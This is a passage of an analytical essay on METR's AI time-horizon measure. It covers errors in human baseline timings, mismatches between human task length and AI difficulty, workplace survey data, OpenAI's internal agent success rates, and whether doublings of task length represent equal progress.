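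Witkin thinks something like the last column is true. Many of METR's baseliners worked outside their speciality. He argues that a specialist can't save much time on a task that takes anyone a minute, but might finish a long one in a fraction of the recorded time. With specialists as baseliners, the recorded times would fall more for long tasks than for short ones, and doubling times would lengthen. He adds that models may have seen public solutions to some of the HCAST tasks in training, which would distort their results unevenly.

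METR did not respond to Transformer's request for comment on the essay. In a post on the method's limitations, addressed to critics in general, a METR author argues that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length can't change the doubling time much. The arithmetic supports this for the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true range would be 11 doublings. Progress would still be exponential, but the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 250, or from about seven months to eight.

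The defence is weaker for recent models because their horizons span a smaller range. Measured horizons grew about 200-fold (7.7 doublings) between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the same fivefold error built up over that range alone, the true doubling time would be more than 40% longer than measured. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the post's author at METR, has raised this problem. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in estimating their length could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

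It isn't clear which way the errors go. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. Their times would then be too short for a typical engineer, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. Ignoring failures also understates the growth, because people fail more often on long tasks. So does counting the time people spend getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as proof that METR's times are inflated, and for short tasks they probably are. But a few minutes of reading add little to an eight-hour task, so correcting for them would lower the horizons of older models and make the recent trend steeper.

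The errors tested so far make little difference to the trend. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, including those that counted failures. Kwa and colleagues earlier repeated their analysis with only the fastest time on each task, and again with only the slowest, and judged their results largely robust. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners got the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data.

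Witkin concludes that the chart can't be saved. His criticisms are strong reasons not to quote a model's horizon as a precise number of hours, but they are much weaker as reasons to doubt the rise in horizons, since a small and unrepresentative group of baseliners can't explain why newer models succeed at tasks that older ones failed. Defenders of the chart point to similar trends in other kinds of work. Witkin replied in the comments at Transformer that many of the human times in those comparisons are annotators' guesses, so they have the same weaknesses as METR's and can't provide independent support.

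### When nobody times the task

Guessed completion times are also becoming more common in METR's own suites, because timing people on long tasks is expensive. The 2,529 hours behind the original study would cover only 63 attempts at a 40-hour task. If half of attempts fail, METR needs six to get three successful times, which at $75 an hour would cost $18,000 in wages for a single task, before bonuses. The longest tasks may also require specialists who charge more and are hard to find.

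METR has checked a few such guesses against actual times. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software repairs, each with an annotator's guess at how long an engineer would need. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners try four repairs that were supposed to take less than 15 minutes, and these took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two repairs with guesses of one to four hours took between two and three hours, as predicted. Annotators had been asked to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, so the time baseliners needed to learn the code may explain why only the short guesses were so far off.

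Six repairs are too few to measure the error precisely, but if the ratings for short tasks are too low, the horizons of older models also come out too low, and progress looks faster than it was. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' guesses may partly explain the difference. METR (2026) also changed its human time estimates for 26 existing tasks when it introduced the January 2026 suite.

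A cheaper alternative is to have language models estimate human completion times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* does this, applying METR's approach to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. The models estimated how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. One advantage over METR's practice is that the imagined worker is the same for every task, whereas METR's baseliners vary in skill and some had AI tools. But nobody measured how long such a worker takes. A language model could misjudge long tasks differently from short ones, as the SWE-bench annotators apparently did, and the results would still fall on a smooth curve. The post reports that a single curve fits its data remarkably well, but that doesn't show that the estimates are right. Checking them would require timing people on a sample of the tasks.

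The BRIDGE method infers human time from AI performance instead of relying on guesses. It first estimates how hard each task is for AI from which models solve it. It then finds how this difficulty relates to human time on tasks where the time is known, and uses that relation to assign times to tasks that nobody has timed. This can be a convenient way to express results from many benchmarks in rough hours, provided the relation holds for the new tasks.

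BRIDGE can't help decide whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI, because it assumes this. Suppose a task takes people ten hours but is as easy for AI models as a typical one-hour task. BRIDGE would estimate that the task takes people one hour, so it would look like another short task that AI can do. Timing people on the task would instead give evidence that a task can take people a long time and still be easy for AI.

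## Which tasks are slow for people but easy for models, and which are the reverse?

An AI can easily do some tasks that take people ten hours and fail at others that take people two minutes. Random mismatches would mostly cancel out over a suite of 200 tasks, but many of these have identifiable causes, so the time horizon a suite gives can vary greatly with the mix of work in it.

### Slow for people, easy for models

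Reading is the clearest example of a task that is slow for people but easy for models. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 670 hours, or 17 working weeks, to read ten million words. An AI system can search that much text quickly by splitting it among many copies of a model. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on why AI had not yet automated more short tasks, also points out that AI systems quickly find facts in texts that most people would need days to read. METR does not count such a search as a long task, because many people could share the reading. That's reasonable, but this definition excludes a large class of tasks that people do much more slowly than models.

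People also forget things. When METR's staff watched recordings of baseliners, they found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding on a network. A model that can recall this information can skip that step, and it can write in one pass a program that a person would build up in pieces. But recall alone makes little difference, because taking a quarter off a task's human time shortens it by less than half a doubling.

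Precise instructions seem to matter far more. In March 2026 Cotra pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor) and ported a huge game. Each job would take a person many weeks or months. The best measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours, but Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on work this well specified.

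In jobs like these, an agent can keep checking whether its work is right. A compiler has to follow a published standard, and a program can test it on code whose correct output is known. The original version of a game shows what the port should do. So the agent can try something, see what fails and try again for as long as the budget lasts. Automatic checking also helps in training, because developers can train models on anything a program can grade, as one of METR's authors notes. Still, three projects don't establish a 100-hour horizon, because a horizon is based on a success rate, which requires counting the projects that failed too. Cotra also says these three results weren't perfect.

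### Quick for people, hard for models

OSWorld is a benchmark of short tasks on an ordinary computer desktop. In 2025 people completed about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. The benchmark's designers examined 550 failures and found misplaced mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of them, often after the agent had planned the right steps.

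Tasks that depend on timing can also be easy for people but hard for models. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a successor to that benchmark, includes a task in which a promotional pop-up keeps moving around a travel-booking page. A person closes it easily. The agent correctly locates the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. This happens partly because the set-up gives the agent still pictures rather than a continuous view of the screen. A system that received live video might do much better without being more capable in other ways.

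Physical work is harder still for models. A METR author cites a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on software, but puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Finally, people fill in what their instructions leave out. METR's maintainers, who knew their own project, took five minutes to finish the commenting job that three AI models failed. One *OSWORLD 2.0* task is to apply for a form that exchange visitors to the United States need, but the financial evidence is missing. The weaker agents submitted the application incomplete when they could have asked the user for the evidence.

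### METR's comparison across fields

In July 2025 METR estimated how much horizons differ between fields, running almost no new experiments. It took nine existing benchmarks with public scores and human times it could find or estimate, and fitted the usual success curve to them, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where a benchmark gave only an overall percentage, METR assumed a curve as steep as the one for software (β of about 0.6) and solved for the horizon that would produce that percentage.

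An agent that completes 40% of tasks lasting about two minutes, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 75 seconds. Horizons for software, science questions and contest mathematics were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, so METR concluded that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate, which put desktop work about two years behind. Bad clicking may not fully explain the gap, because agents also did poorly on WebArena, a set of web tasks in which they could read the page's code. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. For that estimate, METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task.

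The human times in this study are rougher than those in METR's own suite. For programming puzzles, one author based the estimates on how long such puzzles took him when he was preparing for job interviews. Errors by a factor of two or three could easily reverse the order of software and mathematics, but they can't explain a gap of 40 times or more.

For questions about videos, METR found no meaningful horizon. Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is implausible for a model of that generation. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than a question about a short one. To rule out the effect of irrelevant footage, it ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions for which annotators had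 marked the relevant segments. The length of those segments made little or no difference to the model's accuracy.

This is weaker evidence against human completion time than it looks, because a person can skip through a video and answer a question about it in less time than the video runs. METR looked for data on how long people actually take and couldn't find any.

### Longer desktop tasks

By June 2026 AI agents could do most of the two-minute desktop tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of them. The 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* take people much longer, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts in an email account, charges on a bank's website and an employee number from an old report, while new messages arrive that change what it should claim. Opus 4.8 did best of the models tested, completing 20.6% of the tasks.

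The researchers then compared each task's human time with the average score of five models, which could earn partial credit. They called a task hard for agents if that average was below 30% and easy if it was above 70%. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those between 30 minutes and two hours and 44.4% of those under 30 minutes. Only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for agents. The researchers concluded that METR's findings about software transfer only partly to general computer use.

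The result for short tasks is less certain than the percentages make it look. The percentages equal one ninth and four ninths, so the group may have contained as few as nine tasks. The designers also deliberately included particular difficulties, such as moving screens and video editing, so their short tasks probably aren't typical of short desktop work.

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

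A rough calculation suggests that human completion time helps predict scores on the new desktop benchmark from scores on the old one. By METR's shortcut, completing 83.5% of two-minute tasks implies a horizon of about 13 minutes, which in turn implies about 15% success on tasks of 1.6 hours. That is not far from the 20.6% that Opus 4.8 achieved. Task length may therefore be a fair guide within desktop work, but it's a poor one across fields. The 13-minute horizon is about 55 times shorter than the 12 hours that METR estimated for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, on software, so the gap that METR found in 2025 had apparently not closed.

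*AgentTime* (2026) asked two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, to predict how long various jobs would take them and how long they would take a skilled professional. Fable predicted that the professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol predicted about three times as long. The main exception was OSWorld's desktop tasks, where both models predicted that people would be faster. These are only predictions, but they suggest that desktop work remains a relative weakness for models.

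### What messiness adds to length

In its original study, METR tried to measure some of what task length leaves out. It listed 16 properties that make work "messy" and gave each task one point for every property it had. For example, the environment may change while the agent works, an early mistake may be impossible to undo, or an opponent may exploit weak play. A task may also offer no way to check an answer before submitting it, or leave part of the scoring unstated.

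The researchers then compared the AI success rate on each task with the rate predicted from the task's length. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Messiness is a useful second measure, but it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

The average task in METR's suite scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even a score of 9 is almost six points above the average, which would lower the success rate by nearly 50 percentage points if the relationship between messiness and success held that far. The suite had no tasks messy enough to test that.

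Messiness didn't slow progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite. The researchers also chose messiness properties that they expected to be difficult for models at the time, so the list may be worse at predicting what later models find difficult.

It is hard to predict which changes will make a task harder for a model. METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and made the instructions vaguer. These changes raised the human completion time from 24 minutes to 53. On a typical success curve, that increase would lower the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, from 34% to about 21%, but o1's success rate rose to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for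 those exact words, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. When the instructions left out the name, o1 searched more widely.

### Difficulty that hours don't describe

Adam Scholl (2025) objects to measuring difficulty in hours in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Shovelling a canal across Mexico, factoring an enormous number and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine are hard in different ways, and Scholl doubts that one unit can measure all three. He also doesn't see how a time horizon would describe what set Isaac Newton apart from other people.

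METR would accept some of this, since it expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Shannon's five years could not have been included in a task suite anyway, because nobody could have written the instructions beforehand. A measure can also be useful for AI without describing Newton. One commenter pointed out that working memory limits people's thinking, but might hardly matter for minds that had vastly more of it and were limited by something else.

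Scholl worries more that progress on everyday programming may be a poor guide to when AI will be able to make great discoveries. A benchmark can include only problems whose solutions somebody already knows how to recognise. Developers can train models directly on such problems, which Scholl thinks are usually easier than those where much of the work is finding out what a solution would look like. In 2025 he added that none of METR's tasks required a novel thought.

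AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so a lack of novelty is no longer a good reason to expect them to stall. These results don't refute Scholl's rule, because he had named some famous open problems as exceptions to it. Such problems can be extremely hard even though mathematicians know exactly what a proof must establish.

### Tasks that no person has completed

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant of a large grid can be computed with shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications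 grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in his field so far (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

There is no human completion time for proving the conjecture, because METR averages successful attempts and there weren't any. The conjecture stood for nearly 50 years, but that doesn't measure how much work people put into it. Adding up the hours of everyone who tried would give only a lower limit, because they all failed. Survival analysis can use failed attempts, but without a success it can't put an upper limit on the time either. Timing an expert reading the proof now would measure a different task.

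*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes a similar case from the same day. Three researchers published a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, and credited AI with the main ideas. This problem had also been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife had spent roughly two years on it. METR's rule would discard those two years as a failed attempt.

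Such successes also don't mean that AI has a 50% horizon of many years. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. On METR's typical curve for software, an AI with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 10% of the time on tasks that take people about 500 hours, or three months of work. Nobody can say whether 500 hours is a sensible estimate of the time a person would need to solve a famous open problem.

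Cotra suggests that a hard conjecture may be one of the few tasks that truly take a year, since people can split most large projects into shorter tasks. If she's right, the scale is harder to extend, because nobody can time some of the best candidates for the top of it.

### How much an average can bear

Defenders of the time horizon can accept nearly all these exceptions, because they don't need human time to predict how models do on every task. In reply to Scholl, one commenter compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the steady improvement in language models' predictions as developers add data and computing power. Forecasters rely on those laws without a complete theory of why they hold.

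If the mismatches between human time and difficulty for an AI are independent, they largely cancel out over many tasks. If a typical task is ten times easier or harder for an AI than its human time suggests, the average over 100 such tasks is typically off by a factor of only about 1.26.

But the mismatches aren't fully independent. In METR's original study, a task that was unusually hard for one model given its length tended to be unusually hard for other models too, with a correlation of 0.38. A suite can also leave out whole kinds of task. None of the tasks in that study required a mouse, so more tasks like them wouldn't have shown that agents misplace their clicks. Averaging makes it safer to compare models on one suite, but it doesn't justify applying a time horizon measured on software tasks to desktop work. Averaging also works only if human time predicts difficulty on average, which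 is largely true on METR's suite but barely true in a survey of office tasks.

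## Does AI success fall with task length in ordinary work?

In the broadest test so far of AI on ordinary jobs, task length made little difference to success. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI answers to more than 6,000 tasks from across the US economy. The models did an acceptable job 60% of the time, and making a task ten times longer lowered that by only about 6.6 percentage points. On METR's typical curve for software, the same increase would cut a 60% success rate to 17%.

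The study's title contrasts two ways AI could take over work. If success falls steeply with task length, a small improvement takes a model from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, and workers face a sudden change, like a wave. If success barely falls with length, improvements raise it gradually for tasks of every length, like a tide.

### What the workers judged

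The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The MIT researchers used GPT-4 to pick tasks on which a language model could save a person at least 10% of the time. They then collected up to two written examples of each task, 12,078 in all, and had five of 41 language models answer each example. This produced over 60,000 answers to judge.

People with experience of the work scored each answer from 1 to 9, according to how they thought a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant that the answer met the minimum requirements without any editing, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. The main analysis counts 7 or more as a success, so an answer that needed even light editing was a failure. The models scored at least 7 on 60% of attempts, at least 8 on 49.7% and 9 on 27%. The same workers also reported how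 long each task takes a person, mostly between one and ten hours.

The researchers also fitted a separate curve to each of 22 groups of occupations. In 11 of them, success clearly fell with task length, and a tenfold increase in length lowered it by between 3.5 and 9.7 points. In the other 11, length had no detectable effect. Some of those groups had too few ratings for this to mean much, such as farming, fishing and forestry, which had only 175. The result for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners is more convincing, because their curve was almost flat with 5,235 ratings. For that group, a tenfold increase in length probably lowers success by at most five points.

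### Putting the two slopes in the same units

METR's formula gives the loss of log-odds each time a task doubles in length, whereas Mertens and colleagues give the loss for each tenfold increase. Ten is about 3.32 doublings, so METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling is 1.99 per tenfold increase. The last column shows what happens to a 60% success rate when the task becomes ten times longer:

| Curve | Log-odds lost per doubling | Log-odds lost per tenfold increase | Success falls from 60% to |
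|---|---|---|---|
| METR's typical curve for software | 0.60 | 1.99 | 17% |
| METR's data, refitted by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 1.08 | 34% |
| Survey, personal care and service (the steepest group) | 0.12 | 0.39 | 50% |
| Survey, computer and mathematical jobs | 0.09 | 0.29 | 53% |
| Survey, all jobs | 0.08 | 0.27 | 53% |

The first two rows probably differ because the refit used one curve for all of METR's models. A single curve fitted to models of very different ability is flatter than each model's own curve. Either way, METR's curve is four to seven times as steep as the survey's.

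### Why a flat curve gives an unstable horizon

The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their data is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes, the unit that makes the formula agree with the survey's 60% average. At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so log₁₀(*t*) is 1.02/0.27, or 3.78. So *t* is about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours.

Taken literally, this is absurd. The 41 models included small and old ones, and nothing in the survey was newer than 2025. METR's reading for GPT-5, one of the best models of that year, was 3.6 hours. The trouble is that a nearly level line can cross the 50% mark almost anywhere, so tiny changes in its height move the crossing point a very long way:

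| Version of the survey's curve | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Minimum standard (7 or more) | 100 hours |
| The same, with log-odds 0.27 higher at every length | 1,000 hours |
| The same, with log-odds 0.27 lower at every length | 10 hours |
| As good as an average worker (8 or more) | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 0.2 seconds |

Slightly stricter raters could easily change the log-odds of success by 0.27, which is less than seven percentage points. That would change the survey's horizon tenfold, but the horizon on METR's typical curve by only 37%. At the minimum standard, the survey's 80% horizon is under three seconds, which is just as strange because 99% of the tasks take people longer than about six minutes.

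Doubling times have the same problem. Among the leading models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of task that a model could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. Yet success on tasks of an hour and a half rose only from 60% to just over 70% in that time. If success in the survey fell with task length as steeply as it typically does in METR's data, the same yearly gain in log-odds would double the horizon about every 20 months.

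Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, with similar gains on short and long tasks. If the trend continues, they expect leading models to do 88% to 97% of such tasks to the minimum standard by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes progress won't slow down.

### Why the two studies disagree

Subject matter doesn't explain the difference, because computer and mathematical jobs had nearly the same flat curve as other jobs. METR's very short tasks don't explain it either, because the slope changed only from 1.08 to 0.99 when Mertens and colleagues dropped the shortest ones from METR's data.

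A likelier explanation is that the models in the survey never had to carry out a long piece of work. Each prompt contained all the information the task required, and the model replied once, in no more than 700 words. Tasks in the computer and mathematical group took people 20 hours on average. People may spend much of that time finding things out, talking to colleagues and fixing what went wrong, and a self-contained prompt removes most of that work. A METR agent has to explore the files, run its own code and deal with the consequences. If failures build up over many dependent steps, human time should predict failure much better for the agent than for a model writing a page of text. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope of their curve can be read as reflecting how many dependent steps a task has, but they put more weight on the fact that METR's software tasks tend to have one definite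 solution, while office tasks are open-ended.

Errors in the workers' time estimates must have flattened the curve somewhat. If some tasks estimated at ten hours really take two, and vice versa, AI success rates on long and short tasks will look more alike than they are. But the researchers calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as the one they found in METR's data. Estimates can be that far off, as METR saw with a few short software repairs, but it's hard to believe that experienced workers are usually that wrong about their own jobs.

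Rater error is another possible cause of the flatter curve. A person reading a long report can miss a mistake that an automatic test would catch, which would inflate the models' success rates most on long tasks. Random mistakes in pass-or-fail verdicts also flatten the curve, although Mertens and colleagues expect noise in the ratings to matter little. If raters got the verdict wrong one time in five, a true success rate of 90% would appear as 74%, and a true rate of 10% would appear as 26%. This would cut the slope roughly in half, which is not enough to explain a four- to sevenfold difference.

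### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The best way to separate these explanations would be to look at agents doing long pieces of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, provides something close to that for the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

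| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first, and their log-odds of success were lower by about 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. METR's typical drop per doubling is 0.6. Two bands of tasks are too few to estimate the slope reliably, and the kinds of work in them may differ. Still, success in real work at this company fell with length about as steeply as it does on METR's benchmark. The flat curve in the survey is therefore probably due more to one-page answers than to ordinary work being different from benchmarks.

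Success also varied widely with the kind of task. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If both kinds of task were equally long, this gap would be as large as the drop in success on METR's typical curve when a task becomes 16 times longer. Knowing the kind of task would then be more useful for predicting success than knowing whether it takes two hours or eight.

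The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that these percentages describe tasks researchers chose to delegate. They're a poor guide to research as a whole because people usually delegate work they expect an agent to manage. The success rate on everything researchers do would probably be lower. As agents improve, researchers are also likely to trust them with harder tasks of the same length, and the figures would then understate how much the agents improved between March and October.

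The condition "without human intervention" also matters. In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Including those tasks would more than double the success rate. The higher rate would reasonably measure how useful agents are to researchers, but the stricter rate is better for autonomy risk, which concerns what an AI can do without anyone stepping in.

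### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam thinks these workplace figures show that METR's chart, and the forecasts that depend on it, are badly wrong. He argues that a benchmark needs tasks a program can score, which favours clear-cut problems over messy real work. METR found signs of this in its own suite, where messier tasks had lower success rates.

Naam compares 80% horizons. He estimates that by 1 September 2026 the best models had reached 26.7 hours on METR's scale. By his ratios, that is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one implied by Google's, which makes those horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. Google's data come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. The ratios of 33 and 41 mentioned earlier are fairer because they compare each company's workplace data with the estimated METR horizon of the same model. Naam finds that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about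 the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, overshoots by more than that, with ratios of 111 and 114.

Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This seems to be right, but it depends heavily on the choice of 80%. A line through OpenAI's two bands, extended to shorter tasks, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
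|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's rate. The 80% horizon barely changed, because the October line of success against task length was flatter. The 80% figure is also less reliable, since it is extrapolated to tasks of about 15 minutes and the data start at two hours.

Naam lists three of his critics' objections. One is that the capability index he used to infer METR horizons may be a poor basis for the conversion. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could account for part of the 133 and 177, which come from comparing OpenAI and Google with the best models from any company, but not for the 33 and 41. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how well its agents do on its own work, because the company hasn't published comparable data. METR has looked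 at some of it, but Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling parts.

The last objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or that nobody could do from the instructions given, whereas METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite. Even a few impossible requests can greatly lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the October horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore shrink the gap by a factor of two, or even five, but closing it would take an implausible number of them.

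The two kinds of data may also measure different people's time. METR times outsiders, while OpenAI's estimates may describe researchers who already know the project. In METR's small comparison of maintainers and baseliners, the outsiders needed 64 to 93 minutes more per job. Adding that to OpenAI's 12 minutes gives 76 to 105 minutes, which cuts the 33-fold gap to about four- or fivefold. The same correction makes less difference at 50% success, where METR's latest horizons are about a working week. That is some 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and the correction would reduce it to about 11 times. The correction rests on four small jobs and a guess about how OpenAI made its estimates, but it shows that much of Naam's gap could come from whose time is measured.

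The remaining difference is still large. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on its employees' work than on METR's original tasks, although people disagree about how to interpret this. Naam is right that companies should not treat a METR horizon as the length of job they can give an agent without supervision. His data are much weaker evidence that AI progress on ordinary work is slow, since agents at OpenAI doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours in seven months.

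### Work without quick feedback

OpenAI's figures come from jobs in which an agent can often find out fairly soon whether its code runs. Feedback is slower in some of the most important research work. Someone who chooses a new research direction, for example, may wait months to learn whether it was a good choice. Slow feedback also makes it harder to train models for such work.

METR included some of this work in its November 2026 update. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the models are getting better at designing them. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design, and newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

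None of this is much evidence about task length. Researchers could time a person designing an evaluation, but a time horizon also needs a pass mark, and here passing depends on the opinion of a few experts. If they became slightly more demanding, the same work could go from passing to failing. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is real progress, but it can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

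## Is each doubling of hours the same amount of progress?

A doubling time measures how fast horizons grow in hours. Most people who quote one want to know how fast AI systems are improving. It measures that only if every doubling is the same amount of improvement, which means that going from four minutes to eight must be as large a gain as going from four hours to eight.

### Scales that rank and scales with equal steps

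Temperature illustrates what can go wrong. A tube of liquid with unevenly spaced marks can rank tea, bathwater and snow from hottest to coldest, but it can't show whether the gap between tea and bathwater is larger than the gap between bathwater and snow. The Celsius scale has equal steps, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as a rise from 20 to 30. Its zero is arbitrary, though, so water at 60 degrees isn't twice as hot as water at 30. The Kelvin scale starts at a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls these three types of scale ordinal, interval and ratio, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens.

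Hours have a true zero, so eight hours is twice four, and no other scale is needed to claim that the best horizon doubles every few months. Claiming that AI capability is growing exponentially requires a capability scale with equal steps. A ranking of AI systems isn't enough to tell steady progress from accelerating progress, because stretching the top of the scale turns one into the other without changing the ranking.

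METR's logarithmic chart shows time horizons rising in a straight line. If each extra hour of horizon is the same gain, that line means capability is growing exponentially, but if each doubling is the same gain, capability is rising by a constant amount each month.

Physicists had a similar problem with temperature. In 1896 Ernst Mach noted that each liquid expands unevenly in its own way as it warms, so temperature steps that are equal on one thermometer can be unequal on another that uses a different liquid. Mach concluded that there was no fact about which steps were equal until people chose a standard liquid. Thermodynamics avoids this problem by defining temperature without reference to any liquid, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability.

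METR doesn't use release dates when it fits horizons, so the straight line against time is a real finding. But the line can't show that each doubling of task length is the same amount of progress. A criticism from one commenter on *How to game the METR plot* is therefore only partly fair. The commenter thought the result looked circular, since it assumes that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale for competence and then finds that competence rises in a straight line on that scale.

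### Where human time stops mattering

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether doublings are equal in one precise sense, which is how much harder the tasks get for AI. They used METR's public results for 26 AI systems on the January 2026 suite, ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's success curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve *f*, which could bend but never fall:

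log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · *f*(log₂(*t*))

Here α is the ability of a particular AI, β is the same for every AI, and *f* converts human time into AI difficulty. The bends in *f* are also the same for every AI, so they describe the tasks. If *f* were a straight line, the formula would give METR's curve with the same slope for every AI.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes three minutes. An AI whose horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

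Some invented slopes show how large the difference could be. Suppose an AI's log-odds of success fall by 0.1 per doubling inside the flat stretch and by 0.6 per doubling above it:

| Rise in horizon | Doublings | Gain in log-odds required | New success rate on a task that was 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 2.0 | 88% |

The reason for the flat stretch is unclear. Random errors in the human times could flatten the curve. The minutes that baseliners spend reading instructions probably aren't the cause, because a fixed overhead would bring the times of short tasks closer together and make the curve steeper.

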